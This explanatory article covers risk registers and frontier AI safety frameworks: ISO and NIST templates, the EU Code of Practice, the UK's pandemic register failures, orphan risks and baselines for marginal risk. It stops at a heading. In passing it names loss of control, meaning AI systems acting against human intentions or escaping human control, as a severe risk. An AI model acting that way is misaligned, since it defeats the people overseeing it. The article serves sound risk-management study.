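# Risk registers, baselines and review triggers in frontier AI safety frameworks

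## Risk registers and frontier AI safety frameworks

A risk register is the record in which an organisation lists the risks it has identified, with an owner, a level, safeguards and a status for each. Banks, hospitals, building contractors and government departments keep them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly published safety frameworks instead. A safety framework sets out how a developer will assess and limit a few severe risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Registers come from general risk management, which has had standards for decades, while safety frameworks date from 2023. A developer can keep both, and European law now pushes the largest developers some way towards doing so.

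### The vocabulary of risk

Suppose a house has a cellar that would flood about one year in ten if the owner did nothing, and each flood would ruin $20,000 worth of belongings. The one-in-ten chance is the likelihood of the risk, and the $20,000 is its severity. Multiplying them gives an average loss of $2,000 a year, which is one simple way to state the level of the risk. This is the inherent risk, the level before any safeguard. The owner then installs a pump that works four times out of five. The cellar now floods about one year in fifty, and the average loss falls to $400 a year, which is the residual risk. If the owner decided beforehand to accept an average loss of no more than $500 a year, that limit is the risk tolerance, and the residual risk is within it. If wetter winters doubled the rate of flooding, the residual risk would rise to $800 a year and exceed the tolerance, even though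 the owner had changed nothing.

Official definitions of risk differ in a way that matters for AI. *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. Safety standards define risk more narrowly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard for medical devices defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm.

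The objectives in a risk register are those of the organisation that keeps it. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a sample company-wide register that rates each risk by its effect on the organisation's own finances, reputation and mission. An AI developer that copied this scheme could rate a catastrophe by its effect on revenue. The safety definition fits better because people outside the company would bear most of the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice. It uses ISO 31000 for the overall structure of risk management, but for content it gives priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns harm to people.

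Inherent risk and tolerance are hard to use precisely in practice. Inherent risk is partly hypothetical because almost every organisation has already taken some precautions by the time it starts a register, so Quinn and colleagues usually write of "current risk" instead. Tolerance is easy to state so loosely that nobody could ever exceed it. In their email example, "available during the large majority of the day" expresses a general appetite for risk, whereas "no interruption longer than five minutes during core hours" is a tolerance that someone can check.

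### The register in the risk-management cycle

Quinn and colleagues quote ISO's definition of a risk register as a "record of information about identified risks", which a spreadsheet can meet. They also give the US Office of Management and Budget's definition, which adds that the record covers what an organisation has understood about its risks over time. That addition is important because a list that nobody updates shows only what the organisation understood when it was written.

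ISO 31000 describes a cycle, and an organisation fills in its register as it goes through the stages. For example, a developer worried that its model could help unskilled attackers break into computer networks first establishes the context, which includes who will use the model, which laws apply and what criteria will decide whether a risk is acceptable. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of its vocabulary standard, defines these criteria as the terms of reference for judging a risk's significance. The context governs every entry in the register but is not itself an entry. The developer then identifies the risk and creates an entry describing it, its sources and its possible consequences. Next, it analyses the risk to estimate likelihood and severity, taking into account how well the present safeguards work. It evaluates the risk by comparing that result with the criteria. If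 the risk is too high, the developer treats it, which may mean removing its source, making the event less likely or limiting the damage.

Monitoring and recording continue throughout these steps and after treatment ends. Once a new safeguard is in place, the remaining level of risk becomes the current level, and the developer repeats the steps.

The word "evaluation" regularly causes confusion in this cycle. AI developers use it to mean a test of a model, such as a set of hacking exercises. ISO treats such a test as part of risk analysis, and uses "risk evaluation" for the later step of comparing the findings with the criteria. A developer can therefore run many evaluations without having carried out a risk evaluation in ISO's sense.

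### What the standards cover

ISO 31000 applies to any risk in any organisation. It is guidance that ISO says cannot be used for certification, though auditors may use it as a benchmark. Its final clause covers recording and reporting. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the standards require an organisation to document the outcome of each risk evaluation, communicate it, and have people at the appropriate level validate it. The 2018 edition is still the published one, but ISO sent out a committee draft of its successor, *Risk management* (2026), for study and ballot on January 7, 2026, and closed voting on March 1.

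Three further documents deal specifically with AI. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023 by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies the ISO 31000 process to AI. Like ISO 31000, it is guidance and not a standard for certification. It recommends that an organisation setting risk criteria decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep those measurements consistent, and how to deal with several risks that combine or follow one another. It also recommends collecting public information about comparable systems on the market.

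ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a management-system standard that covers how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole, including risk management. Because it contains requirements as well as advice, an outside auditor can certify a company against it. The company must keep documented results of its AI risk assessments, its treatment of those risks and its assessments of a system's impact on people. A risk register is an obvious place to keep much of this. Certification is evidence of a working process, so a company can be certified and still carry a large risk, provided that it has assessed and documented that risk as required.

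NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in the US in 2023, is voluntary and has no certification. It recommends that organisations document why they are building a system, its specific features and requirements, its stakeholders and the relevant features of its setting. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024.

It is doubtful that any of this suits frontier models well. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues judge that ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems with a limited range of tasks, and were mostly drafted before general-purpose models arrived. The first step of ISO 31000 is hard to apply because it calls for a description of the intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years. The review lists newer efforts for frontier AI, none of which is an international standard: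 technical guidance from industry and the UK's AI Security Institute, proposals by independent researchers, and regional measures in Europe, China and the United States.

### How safety frameworks arose

Developers had meanwhile begun to write their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, dates such frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published a primer on such policies around the same time. In May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and more than a dozen leading developers later published frameworks.

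The Forum explains that the framework is a separate document because ordinary risk management was not enough for the worst cases. It reports that many developers have broader policies covering a wide range of risks, and that the framework adds further scrutiny. The framework must also deal with capabilities that no model yet has. An aircraft manufacturer can draw on decades of records of component failures, but a developer asking whether next year's model could help to start an epidemic has little comparable history. The developer relies more on expert judgement and on threat modelling, which means systematically tracing how someone could use a model to cause harm.

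According to the Frontier Model Forum, a framework is most useful for a risk with four features. The model must add to the risk that existing tools, such as search engines, already pose. The possible harm must be very large, on the order of many casualties or tens of billions of dollars in damage. There must be a credible, even if improbable, path to that harm. Finally, the harm must be so fast or so hard to reverse that responding afterwards would be too late. Developers broadly agree that three areas qualify: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour by AI systems that conflicts with human intentions or escapes human control.

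Developers set if-then thresholds for each of these risks. A capability threshold describes an ability that could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. Meta gives the example of PhD-level proficiency in biology. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to assess it more closely, strengthen its safeguards, and then determine whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. The Forum sees this as an advantage because developers don't have to invest in safeguards years before they need them, but still have some in place when the capability appears.

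The European Union has since given the practice legal weight. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models, at present those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, to test their models, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 sets out these duties, which took effect on August 2, 2025. Because its wording is general, the European Commission released a Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, with a long chapter on how to meet them. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing is voluntary but brings a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators treat adherence to the Code as showing compliance with the Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta announced it would, must show in some other way that it complies. Signatories must adopt a safety framework that states what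 risk they consider acceptable, and must write a report for each model justifying the decision to accept its risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

### A full list and a short one

The main difference between a risk register and a safety framework is that a register lists every identified risk, including small ones, and follows each over time. For example, the lowest-priority row in the NIST guide's sample cybersecurity register is a PC stolen from the reception area. The organisation rates the risk low, accepts it and spends nothing on it, but the row stays open and has a named owner. If thieves took three PCs in a month, the owner would be responsible for noticing and would have a place to record it. Most safety frameworks, by contrast,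 cover a few severe risks that the developer selected in advance, and specify what will happen if a model's capabilities reach a certain point.

Conventional risk management also uses short lists. Executives of a large organisation do not read every row, so their staff merge the registers from below and extract what Quinn and colleagues call a risk profile, a ranked inventory of only the most significant risks. A safety framework closely resembles a risk profile. But a profile is drawn from a full register, and anyone with access to that register can see which risks were left out and why. Outsiders cannot do this with most frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the ISO standards. They found that the frameworks tend to name risks but give little detail on how to find them, whereas the standards prescribe a procedure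 for finding risks without naming any. Developers may well keep fuller records internally, but if they do, most have not published how those records connect to the short list.

Risk registers and capability thresholds also measure different things. A register entry gives a level of risk, which depends on likelihood and severity, and some industries state the acceptable level as a number. Aviation allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. A capability threshold is usually a description in words of what a model can do. The 2025 comparison found that the frameworks often do not explicitly map these capabilities to likelihood or consequences, and that it is unclear whether one developer's tiers for different domains, such as biology and cyberattacks, represent equal risk. Risk also depends on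 more than capability. The flooded cellar became more dangerous without any change to the house, and a model's risk can rise because more people use it or because a safeguard has stopped working. A threshold defined purely by capability would not reflect either change.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers combine their frameworks with general standards such as ISO 31000. They credit the frameworks with features that those standards rarely contain, such as early indicators that prompt deeper testing, channels for reporting serious incidents, and stress tests by outsiders. Combining the two seems right for a register as well. The if-then commitments can go in the entries for the severe risks, while the register supplies the complete list of risks and their history.

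The EU Code already requires companies to gather most of the information a risk register needs. As CSET describes it, a company that signs the Code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also search for other systemic risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider factors beyond capabilities, such as a model's tendencies and the degree of human oversight, and estimate the probability and severity of each risk it finds. The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, although it must do so before deciding to deploy. It has to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. The Code's main record is a report on each model, whereas a register would track each risk from one model to the next, so that readers could see whether it was growing.

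## What an entry in the register records

People can track a risk from one model to the next only if every update to its entry records the same kinds of information. No standard specifies what that information must be. Quinn and colleagues at NIST wrote a template for cybersecurity teams that lets each organisation add or remove fields. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter list for AI developers, and a good entry needs parts of both.

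### The general template

The NIST template has twelve columns. The first four give the risk's number, priority, short description and category. The next three give its likelihood, its impact and the two combined, which Quinn and colleagues call exposure and ISO calls the level of risk. Another three give the type, cost and content of the response. The last two record the risk owner and the status, such as open or closed.

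The top priority in the sample register is a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Its likelihood and impact are both rated 0.9, for an exposure of about 80%. The organisation plans to spend $3.7 million dividing up its internal network and improving its backups, and it names an owner and a substitute.

An organisation can respond to a risk by accepting it, avoiding it, transferring it to someone else or mitigating it. The sample organisation transfers the risk that a natural disaster will cut its communications by buying insurance for $125,000, and then marks the entry closed. An AI developer that insures against an AI-assisted attack should keep the entry open, because insurance might pay for some of the damage but would not make the attack less likely.

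Each row is only a summary, so Quinn and colleagues suggest supplementing it with a risk detail record, which holds the assumptions and reasoning that do not fit in a table. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) provides a blank form for one, with separate spaces for the threat's source, the weakness it exploits, the assets affected, and the primary and secondary effects. After a theft of customer data, for instance, the primary effects include the cost of an investigation, and the secondary ones include fines and lost customers. Staff also record when they identified the risk, where their information came from and what the risk depends on. Dependencies matter to an AI developer because it may rely on one filter to control several risks, all of which would rise if the filter failed.

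The form also has room for the likelihood and impact before safeguards, the values staff expect once the planned safeguards are in place, and the values they measure afterwards. If a team expected a safeguard to cut the chance of a break-in from 40% to 10% but later measured 25%, the error would stay on file, and readers of the team's next forecast could allow for it. An AI developer cannot measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe this way because there are too few events to count, but it can check parts of the estimate, such as how often harmful requests get past a filter.

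### What an AI developer adds and drops

Campos and colleagues, who work mainly at the organisation SaferAI, want developers to keep one central register that all employees can consult. They suggest six fields for each risk:

- the risk owner;
- the risk level, both inherent and residual, for the developer's riskiest model;
- the key risk indicators, such as scores on tests of dangerous capability;
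- the state of the safeguards, with key control indicators of how well they work;
- the mapping between the two kinds of indicator, which sets out how strong the safeguards must be at each level of capability, and what residual risk the developer then expects;
- an action plan for the short and medium term, with deadlines, responsibilities and resources.

The mapping is the main addition. Campos and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical rule about Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must reach a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage under 1%. A row in the NIST template describes a response to the current risk, but the mapping commits the developer in advance to safeguards for a capability that its models may not yet have, so it can record the if-then commitments of a safety framework. A cybersecurity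 team needs this less, because the danger from a stolen laptop changes little from year to year, whereas a developer's next model may be much better at hacking than its present one.

The shorter list has no fields for a description, a category, a priority, the cost of the response or the dates of assessments. Leaving out cost is defensible because Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a limit, so a developer that cannot build strong enough safeguards must pause development, whatever the safeguards would have cost. Leaving out the description matters more. Campos and colleagues ask developers to document detailed scenarios, but in a separate risk modelling exercise, so an owner who reads only the six fields would not learn exactly what event to prevent.

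Recording only the riskiest model can also understate the total risk. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. Suppose a developer has three models in use, and each independently adds a 0.5% chance a year of the same disaster. The register would show 0.5%, but the combined chance would be about 1.5%. A developer with several widely used models should record the total as well.

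Choosing the owner is partly a question of power. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice on systemic risks, describes executives who run a risky activity, such as the head of research or the head of product, as the owners of its risks. They can delay a release, but they also have reasons to want it on time. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, therefore monitors how the company manages its risks and may not run research or product development. Campos and colleagues recommend the same separation.

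### How a risk gets into the register

The easiest source of entries is a published list of risks. Campos and colleagues point to one, the AI Risk Repository. They would let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the developer would have to document its reasons.

Published lists contain only risks that someone has already thought of. To find others, developers can use open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour without keeping to a fixed list. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might have assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only through what it had learned in training. If a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, that assumption fails and the developer has to assess the risk again.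 Because red teaming produces many minor findings, Campos and colleagues suggest sorting the results in stages and fully analysing only those that prove significant. They also want outsiders to do some of the testing, with a promise from the developer not to suppress what they find.

Measure 2.1 of the EU Code combines several such sources in one procedure. A company first lists the risks that could be systemic, drawing on research, what it knows about its own and similar models, serious incidents, and near misses (events that could have become serious incidents). It then studies each risk's nature and sources and decides which risks are systemic. Cyber offence and the three other risks that every signatory must assess go on the list regardless.

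A risk is "systemic" only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. This definition excludes many risks on the list, which a full register would also record.

Measure 2.2 then requires the company to develop scenarios for each systemic risk, but lets it decide how many to develop and how detailed to make them. The Code does not require a register. Companies must track their processes and key decisions, but they don't have to keep this information in one place and may compile it when the EU's AI Office asks. That saves work, but a record compiled only on request may lack the history that a register keeps.

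### Why "cyber risk" is a poor entry

If an entry described a risk only as "cyber risk", nobody could estimate its likelihood, because the phrase covers everything from a stolen password to an attack on a power grid. The risk's owner would not know which safeguards to pay for, and after an incident, managers could reasonably disagree about whether the risk had occurred.

Quinn and colleagues ask for a complete scenario that gives the source of the trouble, the conditions that allow it, the resources affected and the result. In one of their examples, builders cut a fibre-optic cable that has no protective conduit, the data centre loses its connection, and the financial systems become unavailable. Each part of the scenario suggests a possible response, so the organisation could protect the cable, lay a second one or arrange another way to run its financial systems.

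Staff can look for scenarios by starting with something that could be harmed or with something that could cause harm. In a hospital example from Quinn and colleagues, staff start with the patient database and ask what could disable it, or start with ransomware and ask which systems it would reach. An AI developer could start with a power grid and ask how a model might help someone attack it, or start with a model's new ability to find software flaws and ask who would want to use it. Starting with the ability is more likely to turn up harms that nobody had connected with AI.

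Analysts can also divide a scenario into steps, which makes estimation possible. Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers do this with event trees, which trace the consequences of a first failure, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Campos and colleagues recommend similar methods for AI.

### An example entry

The entry below applies these ideas to a scenario in which a criminal group uses a model in a large cyberattack. Its figures are all invented.

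| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Category | Cyber offence |
| Scenario | A criminal group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in widely used business software, breaks into many companies and causes at least $500 million of damage |
| Risk owner | The head of product, by name |
| Inherent risk | 2.0% chance a year |
| Safeguards | Filters on requests and answers, identity checks for users of advanced security features, monitoring of suspicious accounts |
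| Residual risk | 0.7% chance a year |
| Risk tolerance | 1% chance a year |
| Key risk indicator | Share of a fixed set of hacking tasks that the model completes without help |
| Key control indicator | Share of serious misuse attempts that get past the safeguards, now 35% |
| Mapping | At the model's present capability, no more than 50% of such attempts may get past |
| Action plan | Repeat both measurements on the next model before its release, and extend identity checks to business customers, with a named person and a deadline for each task |
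| Evidence and dates | Who made each estimate, when and from what information |
| Status | Open, within tolerance |

The inherent risk is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in the scenario. Suppose in any year there is a 20% chance that a capable group tries to use the model in this way, a 50% chance that the model then finds a usable flaw, and a 20% chance that the resulting attack does at least $500 million of damage. The inherent risk is then 2.0%. If 35% of attempts get past the safeguards, the residual risk is 35% of 2.0%, or 0.7%.

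To bring the inherent risk of 2.0% down to the tolerance of 1%, the safeguards must stop at least half of all attempts. They now stop 65%, which leaves the developer some room. If the model improved and the inherent risk rose above about 2.9%, the same safeguards would leave a residual risk above 1%.

Real estimates would be much less certain than these decimals suggest, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking test scores to quantities of risk remains difficult. They propose a Delphi survey, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. If the experts' estimates of the residual risk ran from 0.3% to 1.5%, some would believe the developer was already over its limit. An entry that gave only the middle figure would hide this, so the range belongs in the entry too.

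### The UK's pandemic entries

A register can mislead readers even if it has all the right fields. The UK government has published a national risk register since 2008. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), the last public edition before Covid-19, covered events that could plausibly happen within five years and would cause a civil emergency. It listed pandemic influenza and emerging infectious disease as separate risks.

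In chapter 2 of the 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, the UK government estimated that an influenza pandemic could infect half the population and cause between 20,000 and 750,000 additional deaths, while a new disease might infect about 2,000 people and kill about 100. Covid-19, a new disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* examined the confidential assessments behind these public entries and found the same contrast. The 2019 assessment assumed 820,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from a new disease. The health department had based the new-disease scenario entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. Its expert committee had called such an event likely but said it could not yet estimate likelihood or impact any further. That caveat was later lost, and planners came to treat influenza as the only disease that could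 cause a pandemic.

The Inquiry identified five flaws. Officials relied on a single scenario, planned to cope with a pandemic instead of preventing its spread, overlooked how one emergency could set off others, neglected long-term risks and vulnerable people, and failed to connect the assessment with what the country could do.

The influenza scenario assumed no countermeasures, while the 2019 scenario for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak. The influenza figure was therefore closer to an inherent risk and the new-disease figure to a residual risk, and comparing them made the new disease look even less dangerous. Separate fields for inherent and residual risk in each entry would have made the mismatch easier to see.

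The safeguards in the entries were also doubtful. Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan, never received it and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. It did receive interim plans from two public health agencies, but one was expressly for internal use. An entry that lists a safeguard should therefore point to evidence that the safeguard exists and works. The key control indicator in the example above provides some of that evidence.

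By 2019 the Welsh Government's own register had replaced any specific mention of pandemic influenza with "disruption event", a general term that, like "cyber risk", doesn't identify a specific threat. The scores indicated that officials thought they had become better at limiting a pandemic's effects. The government's most senior civil servant later told the Inquiry that the entries had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

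In Northern Ireland, by contrast, the health department correctly warned in its 2018 to 2019 register that inadequate planning might leave health and social care unable to respond to an emergency. The department still took too little action, and the Inquiry heard that it lacked the resources to do more.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to prepare several pandemic scenarios. She had a point about capacity, and experts across the Western world had agreed that influenza was the greatest threat. The Inquiry accepted that both of the government's scenarios were reasonable to include, but objected that officials had treated them as the only possibilities, even though SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had made a larger coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. An AI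 developer would make the equivalent mistake by planning only for the criminal group in the example entry and ignoring an attack by a state, or one that caused $50 billion of damage.

### Orphan risks

The UK did list new diseases, although its entries on them were wrong. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, is concerned with AI risks that drop off developers' lists altogether. His *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026) compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026.

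Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company removed it. The new version covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 a similar risk returned under the name "harmful manipulation", in a document that OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between. In his view, the risk returned because regulators now influenced the list.

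He identifies four filters that determine which risks a company includes when it writes its own framework: whether it can measure the risk, how severe the harm would be, whether anyone can audit the company's response, and how much managing the risk would hurt its competitive position. He calls the gap between the company's selection and the regulators' selection the "safety differential". The comparison is good evidence about which risks companies publish but weaker evidence about which they manage, since OpenAI kept some controls on persuasion, though without published thresholds or commitments to act.

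A full register would keep such a risk on record. OpenAI could have moved persuasion from its short list to a lower-priority entry, with an owner and a reason for the change. But the same filters can also keep risks out of a register. Campos and colleagues want indicator thresholds for every risk that a developer identifies, and staff who cannot think of a good measure may be tempted not to open an entry. It would be better to let them write "unknown" in the field. The UK's expert committee did roughly this for new diseases, before officials replaced its uncertainty with a number.

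### Registers as ritual

A more general criticism is that registers make managers feel in control without making anyone safer. Helga Drummond argued in the *Journal of Information Technology* in 2011 that registers can lead to ritual decision-making. One of her examples was Toyota, which failed to act even though its register listed the damage that Prius malfunctions could do to its reputation. In the same issue, Alexander Budzier warned that people can mistake the register for the world it describes. A manager who sees "0.7%, within tolerance" may stop asking how anyone arrived at that figure.

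Campos and colleagues write that without regular independent checks, risk management can become "purely performative", and they recommend both external auditors and internal auditors who report to the board. The Welsh and Northern Irish cases suggest that auditors could look for entries whose comforting scores have no supporting evidence, and for alarming entries that have led to no action.

Defenders of registers reply that these failures lie in what registers contain and how people use them, and that better practice can correct both. Budzier himself thought that registers, used sensibly, could get different departments to discuss risks and cooperate. Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that a good register "should drive thinking" about preventing risks as well as handling them. He found that the government used its own assessment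 fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for prevention. Despite its criticisms, the Inquiry recommended a better approach to risk assessment.

The UK's register has since changed. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes an entry for "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, with a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years and a catastrophic impact. The government now has panels of outside experts challenge its assessments, and it prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. Preparing for shared consequences partly answers Hammond's worry about capacity, because the same stockpiles and response teams can serve several scenarios. However, the government still builds its entries around reasonable worst-case scenarios, although the Inquiry had advised it to stop relying on a single one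 for each risk. The new entry is clearly better than the old one, but it is harder to know whether it has made the country better prepared before another pandemic happens.

The defenders' best argument may be that the Inquiry was able to trace the failure to particular assumptions, such as the choice of SARS as the only model for a new disease, because officials had written them down and kept the old versions. Anyone with access to those entries could have questioned the same assumptions before 2020. In July 2019, Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, did raise one of the flaws, the neglect of connections between risks. The official in charge agreed to explore it, and the pandemic arrived within months.

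## Baselines for judging whether a risk has grown

Whether a risk owner should worry about an increase in risk depends on the baseline, the reference level with which the owner compares the current risk. Suppose a new model raises the residual risk in the example entry on cyberattacks from 0.7% to 0.77% a year. The risk is a tenth higher than with the last model, but it is still far below the 2.0% that the old model would have posed without safeguards, and it may be below the risk from a competitor's product. Developers use several baselines, and Ziosi and colleagues found none that they all share.

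### Five baselines

| Baseline | Question it answers | How a developer can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The world without the model | How much danger does the model add? | Past attack rates, expert estimates, and experiments in which some people lack the model |
| The model without safeguards | How much do the safeguards achieve? | Tests of the unprotected model, and separate tests of each safeguard |
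| The developer's previous model | Has this release made things worse? | The same tests on both models |
| Other models already available | Could an attacker get the same help elsewhere? | The same tests on competitors' models |
| A fixed date | How far has the risk moved since then? | Estimates or experiments limited to the tools of that date |

Inherent risk is the risk a model poses without safeguards. Developers once measured the effect of safeguards by repeating their capability tests on the protected model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls that approach flawed and says the company will assess each safeguard instead. One problem is that a model may refuse a test question but still answer a user who disguises the request.

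Comparing a new model with a previous one saves work. Under the same framework, a fine-tuned or smaller version of a model that fell below OpenAI's "High" capability threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless the company has reason to expect a significant gain in capability. This is sensible for one update, but small gains could add up to a significant one over a dozen updates.

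Comparison with other available models matters most for open-weight releases, which anyone can download and modify. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a release adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. A comparison made on release day can also become outdated, because users may later remove the model's protections by fine-tuning it.

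Several developers use a baseline from a fixed date to judge the risk from biological weapons. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's threshold, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is defined relative to the harm expected without generative AI.

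A developer can also mix baselines without pointing it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to meet legal requirements, puts a model in the lowest tier for weapons risks if it offers minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines. The next tier covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. But public resources now include AI models that did not exist in 2021, so a new model could fit both descriptions. OpenAI could avoid the ambiguity by using the 2021 baseline for both tiers.

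### Measuring the world without a model

Researchers can estimate this baseline from history. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method that starts with a scenario and estimates each of its steps as if nobody used large language models. The estimates draw on incident reports, case studies and how often similar events have happened. At least one specialist reviews every scenario in full. The researchers then estimate the same steps with the models in use. The difference between the two sets of estimates is the marginal risk, the risk added relative to a chosen baseline.

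*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios such as phishing, data theft and a ransomware attack on a small company. It compares a baseline with no significant use of AI to a case in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. The result is the risk that AI as a whole adds. A developer could not enter this in a register as its own model's contribution, because part of the risk would remain if the developer withdrew the model.

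The method has no comparable baseline for loss of control. People cannot lose control of an AI system that does not exist, so all of the risk is marginal, meaning that the system adds it.

Developers can run a human uplift study to measure how much a new model helps a particular kind of user, which historical rates cannot show. The study compares people who have the model with people who do not. METR reports that Anthropic ran such trials with novices for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. In studies of weapons and cyber risks, the baseline is usually what people can find by searching the internet, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

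A hypothetical study shows why the control group matters. A developer recruits 300 volunteers with basic training in biology and randomly assigns them to three groups of 100. Each volunteer must plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. The first group can search the web, the second can also use last year's model, and the third can use the web and the new model. Ten people succeed with the web alone, 22 with the old model and 25 with the new one.

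The new model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points compared with the web, but by only 3 compared with the old model. A 3-point difference could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. A developer that tested each model only against its predecessor might therefore find no detectable increase several times in a row, while the help available to a novice kept growing.

Even the 15-point result is evidence about only one step in a scenario, such as the chance that the model finds a usable flaw (50% in the example entry). To estimate the level of risk, the owner still has to estimate how many people would try and how much damage they would do.

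A study with a fixed-date baseline gets harder to run every year. Its control group should have only the tools available in 2021, but today's search engines return answers written by AI, and many volunteers will have learned things from chatbots. The developer would have to restrict the group's tools or reuse results from an old control group, whose members may differ from the new volunteers.

### The case for each kind of standard

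The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts two approaches. A static historical standard fixes the acceptable level of risk at one point in time, such as 2023. A marginal risk assessment measures what a model adds to what is already possible, so the baseline changes as other tools improve.

A static standard is consistent and clear, and no company can loosen it by releasing a dangerous product. The Forum objects that it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals learned to carry out the attack in the example entry with ordinary software, a static standard could make the developer's model look more dangerous even though the model had not changed.

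Marginal risk separates what the developer contributes from what would happen anyway. Using it also stops developers from spending heavily to withhold information that is already in libraries. For these reasons, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) usually prefers it for dangers such as cyberattacks, which exist without AI. But it recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A register that recorded only the percentage would not show this difference.

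The Forum calls the main danger "risk creep", in which many models may each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a great deal. A reckless company can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. Ziosi and colleagues describe the result as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises undetected.

Comparison with existing technology has worked in European transport regulation, where a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues cite GAMAB as a similar approach, but its standard can stay level or tighten over time, whereas a rule that allows each new AI model to be slightly more dangerous than the last loosens the standard with every release.

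### How a moving baseline hides growth

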